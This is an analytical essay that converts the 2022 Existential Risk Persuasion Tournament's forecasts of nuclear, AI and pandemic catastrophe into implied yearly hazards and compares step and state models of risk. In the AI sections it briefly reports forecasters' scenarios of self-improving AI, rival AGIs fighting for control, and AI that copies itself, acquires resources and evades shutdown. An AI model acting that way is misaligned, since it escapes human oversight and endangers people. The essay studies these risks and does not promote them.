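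That check can only rule out high rates. Our survival is more likely at lower rates, so the argument would never reject a forecast of 1 in 200 million. Testing low forecasts takes other evidence, such as how often large asteroids hit the Earth. The check also gives no information about natural catastrophes that kill 10% of people, because our ancestors could have lived through many of them.

This calculation may be biased because only survivors can do it. If a species takes a very long time to develop science, anyone who looks back will see a long record of survival, however dangerous the past was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with models of how long observers take to appear. When observers arise by chance, after one or a few steps, the bias is small. In the single-step model, it raises the limit for a one-in-ten chance by less than a factor of two, and the one-in-a-million limit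 by a factor of about 1.2. The bias is small because, in a very dangerous world, the species that survived long enough to develop science would be those that did so early, and they would look back on a short history.

The argument fails if science always takes close to 200,000 years to develop, because the survival record would then give almost no evidence about the extinction rate. The authors think this is implausible, since biological and cultural change usually involves chance. They add that if the extinction rate were 1 in 10,000 a year, a species would have only a 1 in 200 million chance of surviving the required 200,000 years.

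The historical record is less reassuring about nuclear weapons, which had existed for only 77 years when the tournament took place. With L at one in ten, the same formula rules out only yearly risks of catastrophe above 3%, nearly fifty times the risk the superforecasters expected. Some participants used the "rule of three", which sets the upper limit at 3 divided by the number of years without an event, or about 3.9% a year. Almost any forecast of nuclear catastrophe is compatible with the record, so the forecasters had to rely on other arguments.

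### Nuclear catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute's post on nuclear risk gives median forecasts for five groups. The "nuclear experts" in the table are specialists in nuclear risk, only 13 of whom answered. Experts on other subjects and general existential-risk researchers are separate groups. The public's forecasts come from a survey outside the tournament.

| Group (number answering) | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Hazard per year, 2023–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
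|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% | 0.063% | 0.067% | 0.045% |
| Nuclear experts (13) | 1% | 3.4% | 8% | 0.126% | 0.123% | 0.098% |
| General existential-risk experts (15) | 1% | 3.08% | 7.24% | 0.126% | 0.106% | 0.088% |
| Experts on other subjects (45) | 1.4% | 4% | 8% | 0.176% | 0.134% | 0.085% |
| Public (478) | 4% | 6% | 10% | 0.510% | 0.105% | 0.087% |

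The yearly risk implied by the superforecasters' forecasts rises by 7% after 2030 and then falls by a third after 2050. The rise depends on when we start counting. If the first interval has seven years, as in Clancy's count, the same 0.5% risk by 2030 gives 0.072% a year. The yearly risk then falls to 0.067% after 2030 and 0.045% after 2050.

The last forecasts came in two months before January 2023, so the interval is, if anything, slightly longer than eight years. The natural extinction forecasts also fit eight years better than seven, since the hazards for the first two periods match with an eight-year interval and differ by 14% with a seven-year one. Even so, the early rise deserves no weight, because a forecast of 0.53% by 2030 instead of 0.5% would make the hazard constant until 2050, and nobody can tell those two probabilities apart.

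The later fall is more interesting because all five groups show it, with the hazard dropping by between 17% and 36% from 2031–2050 to 2051–2100. At a constant hazard, the superforecasters' forecast for 2100 would have been about 5%, but they gave 4%. Forecasters may expect the world to handle its arsenals better after 2050, but the difference is only one percentage point, smaller than the twofold margin from the natural disasters. Several of the forecasts for 2100 are round numbers, and rounding can easily shift them by that much.

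The implied hazard can also fall when a forecaster doesn't expect the world to become safer. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk of nuclear catastrophe is 0.6% every year and a 90% chance that it is only 0.005%, with the risk staying constant in either case. The forecaster's cumulative probabilities would be 0.50% by 2030, 1.67% by 2050 and 4.09% by 2100, very close to the superforecasters' medians. The implied hazard falls because every decade without a catastrophe makes the higher-risk case less likely.

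These figures are invented, but they represent real uncertainty. According to the institute, the teams could not agree on a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. Most said it was zero, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki together killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted any hostile use of a nuclear weapon, which gives one or two events in 77 years, depending on whether the two bombings count separately. Some excluded even these bombings because they considered the Second World War exceptional. One team wrote that the choice of base rate could change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

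People who gave higher forecasts tended to put more weight on near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis and false alarms during the Cold War. Some listed the incidents and estimated the probability that each would have led to war. But there is no agreed list, some incidents may still be secret, and the probabilities are guesses. Many forecasters argued for lower probabilities because it is hard to kill 10% of humanity. Terrorists with one bomb could not do it, since it would take a large number of weapons aimed at cities or a severe nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail.

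### Any use of a nuclear weapon

The tournament also asked about a smaller event, the use of a nuclear weapon that kills more than 1,000 people. The 37 superforecasters who answered put the probability at 1.5% by 2024 and 4% by 2030. If both dates mean the end of the year, the risk is 0.76% a year for 2023 and 2024 and 0.43% a year for the next six years, a drop of more than 40%. The yearly risk also falls in every other group's forecasts, though very few experts answered (only four nuclear specialists).

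The forecasters gave a reason for the fall in yearly nuclear risk. The war in Ukraine had begun in February 2022, and the scenario teams mentioned most often was Russia using nuclear weapons in response to defeat or a threat to Vladimir Putin's government. One team described two camps, one that spread the probability evenly over time and one that believed the period to the end of 2024 was unusually dangerous. A median between these camps would show a moderate fall, as the forecasts do. This makes the fall more credible than the small movements in the catastrophe forecasts, for which nobody seems to have offered a reason tied to particular dates. The start date still affects the rates, especially over such a short first interval. If we count from the close of the tournament in October 2022, the first rate drops from 0.76% to 0.70%.

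The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2030 at about an eighth of the chance of any deadly use of nuclear weapons. That ratio seems plausible, since many of them thought a small nuclear exchange would kill less than 10% of humanity. It is approximate because fewer than half of the people who answered the catastrophe question also answered the one about use.

### Nuclear extinction

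For extinction the same people's forecasts imply a very different path.

| Group (number answering) | Extinction by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Hazard per year, 2023–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% | 0.00013% | 0.00045% | 0.0013% |
| Nuclear experts (13) | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% | 0.0025% | 0.0050% | 0.0086% |
| General existential-risk experts (14) | 0.03% | 0.17% | 0.7% | 0.0038% | 0.0070% | 0.0106% |
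| Experts on other subjects (44) | 0.01% | 0.071% | 0.19% | 0.0013% | 0.0031% | 0.0024% |
| Public (478) | 1% | 1% | 2% | 0.126% | 0% | 0.020% |

The superforecasters' hazard for nuclear extinction rises tenfold between the 2020s and the second half of the century, while their hazard for nuclear catastrophe falls by a third. Counting seven years in the first interval reduces the rise to ninefold, so the start date can't explain it. The rise also far exceeds the twofold margin from the natural disasters. The nuclear specialists' hazard for extinction rises about three and a half times. The public's median answers imply that nuclear extinction is impossible between 2031 and 2050, which respondents are unlikely to have meant.

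The two paths are consistent if a growing share of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction. Dividing the yearly risk of extinction by the yearly risk of catastrophe gives that share for each period. For the superforecasters, it is 1 in 500 through 2030, 1 in 150 from 2031 to 2050 and 1 in 35 after that, a fourteenfold increase. For the nuclear specialists, it rises from 2% to 4% to 9% over the same periods.

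To believe this, a forecaster would need to think that a nuclear war in 2075 would be far more likely to kill everybody than one in 2027. Much larger arsenals might make that true, but the superforecasters who forecast the world's total number of warheads expected a 6% increase, from 12,700 in 2024 to 13,500 in 2040. They expected the number of nuclear-armed countries to rise from 9 to 11 by 2050. Neither change is nearly large enough to justify a threefold rise in the share by mid-century, let alone what comes after. Perhaps some of them imagined new weapons after 2050, which the tournament did not ask them to forecast.

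Doubt about nuclear winter, the main source of disagreement about extinction, can't explain the rise either. Some forecasters thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would. But whether the nuclear winter models are roughly right doesn't depend on whether the war happens in 2027 or 2075, so doubt about them lowers the share in every period by about the same factor.

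Delay might explain part of it. Extinction through famine and cold could take years, so a war in 2029 might not reduce the population below 5,000 until after 2030. If extinction always came five years after the war and the share of wars leading to it never changed, only wars before the end of 2025 would count towards the 2030 forecast, which cuts the relevant period from eight years to three. The extinction forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 should then be in a ratio of about 1 : 8 : 20, but the superforecasters' are in a ratio of 1 : 10 : 74. A five-year delay therefore accounts for most of the rise between 2030 and 2050 but very little of the rise between 2050 and 2100.

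The median forecaster for catastrophe may be a different person from the median forecaster for extinction, so the share is a ratio between two medians and may not match any forecaster's opinion. For natural disasters, the same division gives a share of 15% up to 2030 and 8% afterwards, although nothing about asteroids would make them less lethal after 2030. This drift is twofold and in the opposite direction, so a fourteenfold rise looks less like an artifact of using medians. But the drift also shows that the share is not stable even in an easy case.

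My reading of the evidence would be that the near-term extinction forecasts are too low relative to the others.

If the share were the same at every date as in the superforecasters' figures for 2100, their forecast for 2030 would be about 0.009%. They gave 0.001%, perhaps because a person who thinks an event is practically impossible within eight years writes down a very small number. Writing 0.001% instead of 0.009% makes the hazard after 2050 look several times higher by comparison, though the choice feels minor.

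The two groups also disagreed more about extinction than about catastrophe. The specialists' figure for catastrophe by 2100 was twice the superforecasters', and their figure for extinction was more than seven times as high. The institute suggests that they differed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Forecasters who gave low figures pointed out that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that some people live on remote islands or in the Arctic. Earlier estimates vary even more. The 2008 Oxford survey gave a 1% chance of extinction from nuclear war before 2100, and a 2015 report by Pamlin and Armstrong gave a 0.005% chance of an "infinite impact" by 2115.

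### Later nuclear forecasts

Later forecasts tend to give one date each, so they add little about how the risk changes over time. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) lists several from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. In May 2023 these included a 31% chance of a non-test nuclear detonation before 2035 and a 23% chance of a third world war by 2050. At a constant hazard, the first implies about 3.2% a year, several times the superforecasters' rate for a nuclear weapon that kills more than 1,000 people. The Metaculus question also covers detonations that kill nobody, which may explain some of the gap.

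The forecasts of 31% by 2035 and 23% by 2050 describe different events and come from different crowds, so they can't be combined into a term structure. Doing so would imply a negative hazard between 2035 and 2050. The same list includes a 2% chance that a nuclear war kills at least 10% of humanity by 2050, from about 30 XPT participants. This is close to the 1.83% from the full group of superforecasters but isn't an independent check on it.

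### Total risk

The XPT had a separate question about the risk from all causes together. The superforecasters' medians for catastrophe were 0.85% by 2030, 3.85% by 2050 and 9.05% by 2100. These imply a hazard of 0.107% a year until 2030, 0.154% from 2030 to 2050, and 0.111% from 2050 to 2100. Their forecasts for AI, which are close to zero until 2030, account for about three quarters of the rise. The fall in the nuclear hazard accounts for about half of the decline after 2050. Both changes are smaller than a factor of two, so they could also come from the way people answered.

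The superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.01% by 2030, 0.3% by 2050 and 1% by 2100. The implied hazard is 0.0013% a year until 2030, 0.0145% from 2031 to 2050 and 0.0141% after that. This path is stepwise, rising almost twelvefold and then staying level. Taken literally, it means that humanity enters a permanently more dangerous state at around the end of 2030. A forecaster might well expect new technology to cause a lasting rise in risk, but few would expect the rise to coincide with the first date in the questionnaire.

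The causes also add up to less than the total. The superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2030 from AI, nuclear war and natural disasters sum to 0.0015%, about a seventh of their 0.01% for all causes. For extinction by 2100, with pandemics included, the sum is 0.47%, a little under half of the total. Some of the remainder could be for dangers that the tournament did not ask about. Medians also don't add the way one person's probabilities do. If three forecasters each give 1% to a different cause and nothing to the other two, the median for every cause is zero, while the median total is 1%.

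The experts' totals by 2100 were much higher, at 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction. Averaged over the 78 years, these are 0.29% and 0.08% a year, compared with 0.12% and 0.013% for the superforecasters. This difference between the groups is larger than most changes over time within either group's forecasts. Nuclear war accounts for only part of it, since the specialists and superforecasters were four percentage points apart on nuclear catastrophe and eleven points apart on the total.

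## AI catastrophe and extinction in the 2022 tournament

The XPT superforecasters' forecasts imply a yearly risk from AI that starts near zero and climbs steeply after 2030. Their forecasts for nuclear catastrophe imply a nearly level yearly risk, so their views about timing matter much more for AI.

The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Teams that argued AI was advancing quickly cited GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and Google systems from 2022 such as PaLM and Imagen. The forecasts reflect what informed people thought about the risk in 2022, and anyone who wants current opinion needs newer ones.

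### Converting the medians

The AI questions used the same definitions of catastrophe and extinction as the nuclear war questions. Hadshar gives separate medians for the superforecasters and the AI specialists.

| Event and group (number answering) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Hazard per year, 2023–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.0013% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
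| Catastrophe, AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.044% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Extinction, superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 0.000013% | 0.0015% | 0.0070% |
| Extinction, AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 0.0025% | 0.054% | 0.039% |

Both groups' forecasts imply that the yearly risk of AI catastrophe rises after 2030 and falls after 2050. In the superforecasters' forecasts, it grows 29-fold and then drops by a fifth. In the experts' forecasts, it grows more than fivefold and then drops by over a third.

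The rise after 2030 is far larger than the doubling in the natural disaster forecasts. Its exact size means little because it depends on the tiny forecast for 2030. If the superforecasters had given 0.1% by 2030 instead of 0.01%, with the same forecasts for 2050 and 2100, their implied hazard would have risen only by a factor of two and a half. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that he and his colleagues don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low.

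The fall in hazard after 2050 is weaker evidence. The superforecasters' hazard would have been constant from 2031 to 2100 if their median for 2050 had been 0.62% instead of 0.73%, and the experts' would have been constant with 3.8% instead of 5%. All five groups' nuclear hazards also fell by similar proportions after 2050. People may add too little extra risk for the most distant date, whatever the danger.

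For extinction, the experts' forecasts again imply a yearly risk that rises after 2030 and falls after 2050. The yearly risk implied by the superforecasters' forecasts keeps rising, about 120-fold after 2030 and almost fivefold after 2050. Rounding can't explain the second rise, because a constant yearly risk from 2031 to 2100 would have required a 2050 forecast of 0.11%, nearly four times what the superforecasters gave. They put about 92% of this century's extinction risk after 2050, compared with 63% for the experts.

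The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about the near future. The experts' yearly extinction risk is 200 times the superforecasters' through 2030, 36 times from 2031 to 2050, and between five and six times after that. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups did about equally well on the short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which gives little reason to prefer either group's forecasts.

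Calculated as for nuclear war, the superforecasters' forecasts imply that 1% of AI catastrophes through 2030 would end in extinction, killing almost everyone, as would 4% of those from 2031 to 2050 and 25% of those after 2050. The experts' forecasts imply 6%, 23% and 25%. The two groups agree about the period after 2050, but the experts' share is already close to that level from 2031 to 2050.

A rising share makes more sense for AI than for nuclear war. A fairly limited system might help start a war or build a pathogen that kills a tenth of humanity. Killing everyone would probably take a much more capable system, and most forecasters expected AI to keep improving. Very small numbers for 2030 may still exaggerate the rise, as they probably did for nuclear war.

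### The best predictors of other people's answers

Hadshar gives separate medians for the fifth of each group with the best reciprocal scores, which comes to 16 superforecasters and five AI experts.

| Event and group (number) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Hazard per year, 2023–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters (16) | 0.001% | 0.46% | 1.82% | 0.00013% | 0.023% | 0.028% |
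| Catastrophe, AI experts (5) | 0.03% | 0.5% | 3% | 0.0038% | 0.024% | 0.051% |
| Extinction, superforecasters (16) | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% | 0.000013% | 0.0001% | 0.0017% |
| Extinction, AI experts (5) | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% | 0.00004% | 0.0040% | 0.0032% |

The catastrophe forecasts no longer imply a hump in yearly risk. After 2050, the risk rises by a fifth in the superforecasters' forecasts and doubles in the experts'. Only the experts' extinction forecasts still imply a hump, in which the risk falls by just 20% after 2050.

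These samples are too small to settle how the yearly risk changes over time. The median of five experts is a single person's answer. If that person had given a 0.9% chance of catastrophe by 2050 instead of 0.5%, the yearly risk would have stayed level after 2030. The superforecasters' result is slightly more reliable, but it still depends on the middle two of 16 answers.

The best scorers in both groups gave lower forecasts than their colleagues, which might be a reason to trust the lower numbers more, but the scoring method may also explain the difference. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest proponents of AI risk overestimated the long-range AI forecasts that others would make, so they lost points under reciprocal scoring. Choosing the best scorers therefore removes many of the most worried people, and would do so even if they were right about AI.

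### One transition with an uncertain date

If AI risk is a step risk, the forecasters' uncertainty about when very capable AI will arrive could turn the spike in yearly risk into a smooth hump.

Write G(t) for the chance that the transition has happened by date t, and q for the chance that it ends in catastrophe. If a catastrophe follows the transition at once, and nothing else can cause one, the cumulative probability is

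F(t) = q × G(t)

and the hazard is

λ(t) = q × g(t) / [1 − q × G(t)]

where g(t) is the slope of G(t), the chance per year that the transition arrives at date t. When q is small, the denominator stays close to 1 and the hazard rises and falls with g(t). A forecaster who thinks AI will probably arrive around mid-century, and is less likely to arrive much earlier or later, will have a hazard that peaks around mid-century.

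The experts' catastrophe forecasts fit this model well. Suppose the arrival date follows a bell curve centred on 2053, with a standard deviation of about 12 years, and the transition has a 12% chance of ending in catastrophe. This gives the experts' median forecasts of 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. The yearly risk would peak at about 0.43% in 2054 and fall to about 0.004% by 2090. The average yearly risk falls by only about a third, from 0.24% in 2030–2050 to 0.15% in 2050–2100, because the peak is close to the boundary between the two periods.

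The good fit is weak evidence that the experts thought this way, because the model has three adjustable numbers and only three forecasts to match. The forecasts also fit a transition that has a 24% chance of ending in catastrophe and a 1.5% chance of happening by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 50% by 2100. Half the chance of the transition then lies after 2100, so a world that reaches 2100 without a catastrophe still faces a 14% chance of one, whereas in the first version humanity is safe from this danger by then.

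Asking separately about arrival and danger would resolve this, and one estimate listed by Hadshar does so. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that people will be able to build AI systems with advanced planning abilities by 2070. He then gave 80% that there will be strong incentives to deploy them, 40% that safe systems will be much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that seek power, and 65% that some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do great damage, such as more than $1 trillion worth. Multiplying all four gives about a 14% chance of such damage by 2070. Multiplying the last three gives 21%, the chance of such damage if these systems become possible. If systems that arrive after 2070 would be just as dangerous, his total would rise towards 21% for later dates.

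If one transition can cause either a catastrophe or extinction, and either would follow immediately, cumulative extinction risk should be the same fraction of cumulative catastrophe risk at every date. The experts' fractions for 2050 and 2100 fit this, at 22% and 25%, but their fraction for 2030 is only 6%. The superforecasters' fractions do not fit, because they rise from 1% by 2030 to 4% by 2050 and 18% by 2100.

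A delay between catastrophe and extinction could reconcile the superforecasters' forecasts with the step model. If a quarter of AI catastrophes led to extinction 17 years later, the superforecasters' catastrophe forecasts would imply an extinction risk of about 0.03% by 2050 and 0.41% by 2100, close to the 0.03% and 0.38% they gave. But they may not have had a delay in mind, since gradual growth in AI's ability to kill everyone would produce similar numbers. In that case, extinction would be a state risk that increases over time.

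### Forecasts that assume AGI by 2070

After the tournament, the institute asked participants in a survey to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arisen by 2070, and to give the chance of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world to a similar degree. In a parallel pair of questions, it asked them to suppose transformative AI (TAI) instead, which it defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15% above its previous peak. Hadshar compares the answers with the same people's earlier forecasts.

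| Forecast | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts (21 to 23) |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, nothing assumed | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Extinction by 2100, if TAI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, if TAI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

These are the only XPT forecasts for AI that reach past 2100, so they are valuable evidence about whether the danger passes. The superforecasters' forecasts imply different answers depending on the year we start counting from.

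| When the AGI risk starts | Superforecasters, to 2100 | 2101–2200 | AI experts, to 2100 | 2101–2200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 (78 years) | 0.013% a year | 0.020% | 0.079% a year | 0.011% |
| End of 2070 (30 years) | 0.034% a year | 0.020% | 0.21% a year | 0.011% |
| Any year from 2023 to 2070, equally likely (54 years on average) | 0.019% a year | 0.020% | 0.11% a year | 0.011% |

If we count from 2023, the superforecasters' forecasts imply that yearly risk rises by more than half after 2100. If the risk instead starts when AGI arrives, and that happens at the end of 2070, yearly risk falls by about 40% after 2100. If AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2023 to 2070, yearly risk barely changes. The break-even arrival date is around 2050, so yearly risk rises after 2100 for a forecaster who expects AGI before then and falls for one who expects it later.

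The years of risk are better counted from AGI's arrival, since AGI cannot kill anyone before it exists. But the survey question fixes only the latest date on which AGI could arrive. Without knowing when each superforecaster expected it, we cannot tell from their answers whether they thought the danger would grow or fade. Their answers are consistent with a constant yearly risk that begins when AGI arrives and continues indefinitely. If AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time up to that latest date, a constant risk that reaches 1% by 2100 would reach 2.8% by 2200, close to the 3% they gave.

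The experts' hazard falls by more than a factor of seven whichever starting date we choose. If the risk stayed constant after AGI arrived, their 6% by 2100 would become 16% by 2200, but they gave only 7%. They seem to have thought that if AGI didn't kill everyone within a few decades, it probably never would, which is the pattern of a step risk. This result rests on the answers of 23 people, but rounding in the 6% and 7% is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

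The experts' answers about transformative AI (TAI) imply a smaller fall in yearly risk. If the risk stayed constant after TAI arrived, 3% by 2100 would become about 8% by 2200, but the experts gave 5%. They may have been less sure that rapid economic growth marks the dangerous time.

The wording of the question affects all of these results because, as Hadshar quotes it, the question asks about human extinction without naming AI as the cause. Hadshar's statement that superforecasters "more than quadruple" their forecasts compares this figure with an earlier forecast of extinction caused by AI alone. In the main tournament, the median forecasts of extinction from any cause by 2100 were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, the same answers the two groups gave when told to assume AGI by 2070. The groups are not quite the same, since the 6% comes from experts in every field, and many respondents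 probably thought the question was about AI. But if they answered it as worded, assuming AGI may have made little difference to their forecasts, and the extra two points superforecasters gave for the 22nd century could be for extinction from any cause.

If respondents did mean extinction by AI, their answers imply an upper limit on the chance they gave to AGI by 2070, because the risk from AI by 2100 must be at least that chance multiplied by the risk if AGI arrives by then. For the superforecasters, a 0.225% risk by 2100 and a 1% risk given AGI by 2070 imply a limit of about 23%. For the experts, the limit is 33%. These limits are rough because they are ratios of medians, but they suggest that respondents either had fairly long timelines or didn't check that their answers were consistent.

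### The forecasters' reasons

Each team wrote a summary of its members' main arguments, and many of these summaries link AI risk to the arrival of advanced AI. One of the two core disagreements that Hadshar identifies is whether sufficiently advanced AI would exist by the dates in question. One team wrote that a catastrophe of this size would probably require AGI, and that many experts doubt that current methods can produce it. Another thought that AGI would need at least one fundamental breakthrough, and that the timing of breakthroughs is extremely hard to predict. People who reason this way are mostly uncertain about when AGI will arrive and have a separate opinion about what happens afterwards, as in the step model.

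Some of the arguments about the transition itself also suggest that most of the risk would come in a short period after the breakthrough. Several teams described an AI that improves its own design until it far surpasses people, and one expected a feedback loop after a large enough increase in computing power. Others said that developers might get only a few attempts at making such a system safe.

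Other arguments suggest that the danger would last. One team argued that a single careless developer would be enough to cause disaster, a risk that would remain for as long as people can build dangerous systems. Another thought the chance of AI leading to nuclear war was growing because armed forces adopt technologies they don't understand. This danger doesn't require AGI and would build up gradually, which could help explain why the experts gave AI a 0.35% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A third possibility was that several AGIs would fight for control of the future and kill humanity in the process.

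The teams also gave reasons to expect the risk to fall. Research on AI safety was growing, AI might help with that research, and the tools that make pathogens easier to design might also make vaccines easier to design. These are reasons to expect a gradual decline rather than an abrupt end.

Forecasters who doubted that AI would cause extinction most often pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand in uncontacted tribes, and asked why an AI would bother to hunt them down. This explains why extinction forecasts are lower than catastrophe forecasts, but not why the gap should narrow with time, since remote people are about as hard to reach in 2040 as in 2090. One team's argument does depend on time, because it stressed how hard it would be to kill some eight billion people within 78 years. On this view, an earlier deadline rules out more of the possible routes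 to extinction, so the yearly risk implied by the forecasts rises over the century.

The written reasons therefore support the step model for the arrival of AI and a mixture of models for what comes after it. But they summarize what several people said, and few of them are about particular dates. So we can't tell from them how many forecasters based their answers for 2030, 2050 and 2100 on a view of when AI would arrive, and how many gave three separate answers.

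### Sceptics and concerned forecasters in 2023

The institute followed up the disagreement with a smaller study of 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants in April and May 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the study. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the XPT who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them.

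The organisers chose participants for their disagreement, so the size of the gap between the groups does not show how divided experts are in general. The study is more useful for showing how each group spread its forecast risk over time.

Its main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million for at least a million years. Participants read, argued and forecast for eight weeks, and the median time spent was 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the concerned group. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had started to respond to AI, not because the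 sceptics had persuaded them.

At one participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction caused by AI or its misuse, a halving of the human population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. The table treats each forecast as the chance that the first such outcome happens in that period.

| Group | Before 2100 | 2100–2200 | 2200–3023 | None by 3023 | Hazard per year, to 2100 | 2101–2200 | 2201–3023 |
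|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned (11) | 35% | 3% | 1% | 60% | 0.55% | 0.047% | 0.002% |
| Sceptics (11) | 7.6% | 12% | 20% | 70% | 0.10% | 0.14% | 0.035% |

The concerned group's forecasts imply a yearly risk that falls almost twelvefold after 2100 and about twenty-four-fold after 2200. This fits a time of perils that ends around 2100, or possibly sooner, since the forecasts don't break down the years before then. The sceptics' yearly risk rises by more than a third after 2100, then falls to a quarter of its peak. It is lower than the concerned group's this century but three times as high in the 22nd.

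The sceptics spread their probability over the thousand years more evenly than the other group, as Rosenberg and colleagues note, but their yearly risk is still far from constant. If it stayed at its level before 2100, the chance of a bad outcome by 3023 would be about 64%, roughly twice the 30% they gave. Their medians for the separate periods and for no bad outcome add up to almost 110%, which is possible because medians need not add up to 100%. If we use the 70% for no bad outcome instead of adding up the periods, their yearly risk after 2200 is half as large, at 0.017%. The risk falls after 2200 with either method. The rise after 2100 is well within the margin seen in the natural disaster forecasts.

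These outcomes are much broader than extinction. The sceptics gave them a 7.6% chance by 2100, over sixty times their figure for existential catastrophe. Extinction risk may not change over time in the same way.

The two groups agreed that by 2100 AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the 11 sceptics answering "never".

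If AI risk comes as a step, at one dangerous transition, forecasters who expect powerful AI this century may still put that transition centuries later. The sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that companies and governments would take a long time to adopt new systems. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, while the concerned group gave 4%. The Forecasting Research Institute says it needs more research to explain why the sceptics see such a long gap between powerful AI and AI that replaces humanity as the driving force.

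One sceptic said that his view would be very different if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. He thought AGI would take longer to build than people expected, then need time to become misaligned (acquire aims that conflict with ours), and then take a long time to kill everyone. Similar delays could explain the superforecasters' rising extinction hazard in the XPT. This is one participant's reasoning, but nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters who had taken part in that tournament.

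The study also tested how a few quiet years would change participants' forecasts. The most useful question for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. If no group reached that conclusion, the concerned participants' median forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 would fall only from 25% to about 23%. The small change fits a forecaster who thinks the danger is most likely to come in the 2040s, and whose forecast already assumed roughly seven safe years. Someone who expected the danger to come in the next few years would have to lower their forecast much further.

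## Engineered pandemics: a published conversion

Clancy's report on the returns to science contains the fullest published conversion of the tournament's forecasts into yearly risks. Faster science may bring forward the day when a small group can engineer a deadly virus. In his economic model, stopping science for one year delays that day by a year, but society also loses a year's worth of gains in income and health. To compare the two, he needs to know how much more dangerous each year becomes after that day. The tournament's questions didn't cover this figure, so he derives it from the forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100.

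He calls the dangerous period the "time of perils", but he uses the phrase more narrowly than most writers do, to cover only engineered biology. On his path, the yearly risk jumps and then stays at its new level until something transforms civilisation.

These figures come from the report's May 2024 version. The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, released Hinge's *Evaluation 1* and Lewis's *Evaluation 3* of the report that November, and Clancy's response in December.

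### The forecasts and their yearly rates

Forecasters in the tournament estimated the chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of the world's population within a five-year period, and the chance that a non-engineered one would. One per cent is about 80 million people, roughly eight times the excess deaths from Covid-19 in 2021 but a tenth of the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe. The table gives the yearly rates that Clancy published.

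| Pathogen and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Rate per year, 2023–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered, superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Engineered, biosecurity experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% | 0.18% | 0.35% | 0.05% |
| Not engineered, superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| Not engineered, biosecurity experts | 1% | 5% | 8.14% | 0.14% | 0.21% | 0.07% |

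The first rate in each row uses his seven-year count.

Clancy thinks these rates are consistent with a time of perils. In both groups' forecasts, the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic is higher between 2030 and 2050 than before 2030. The experts' rate for engineered pathogens nearly doubles, while their rate for natural ones rises by half. The superforecasters' rate for natural pathogens falls slightly.

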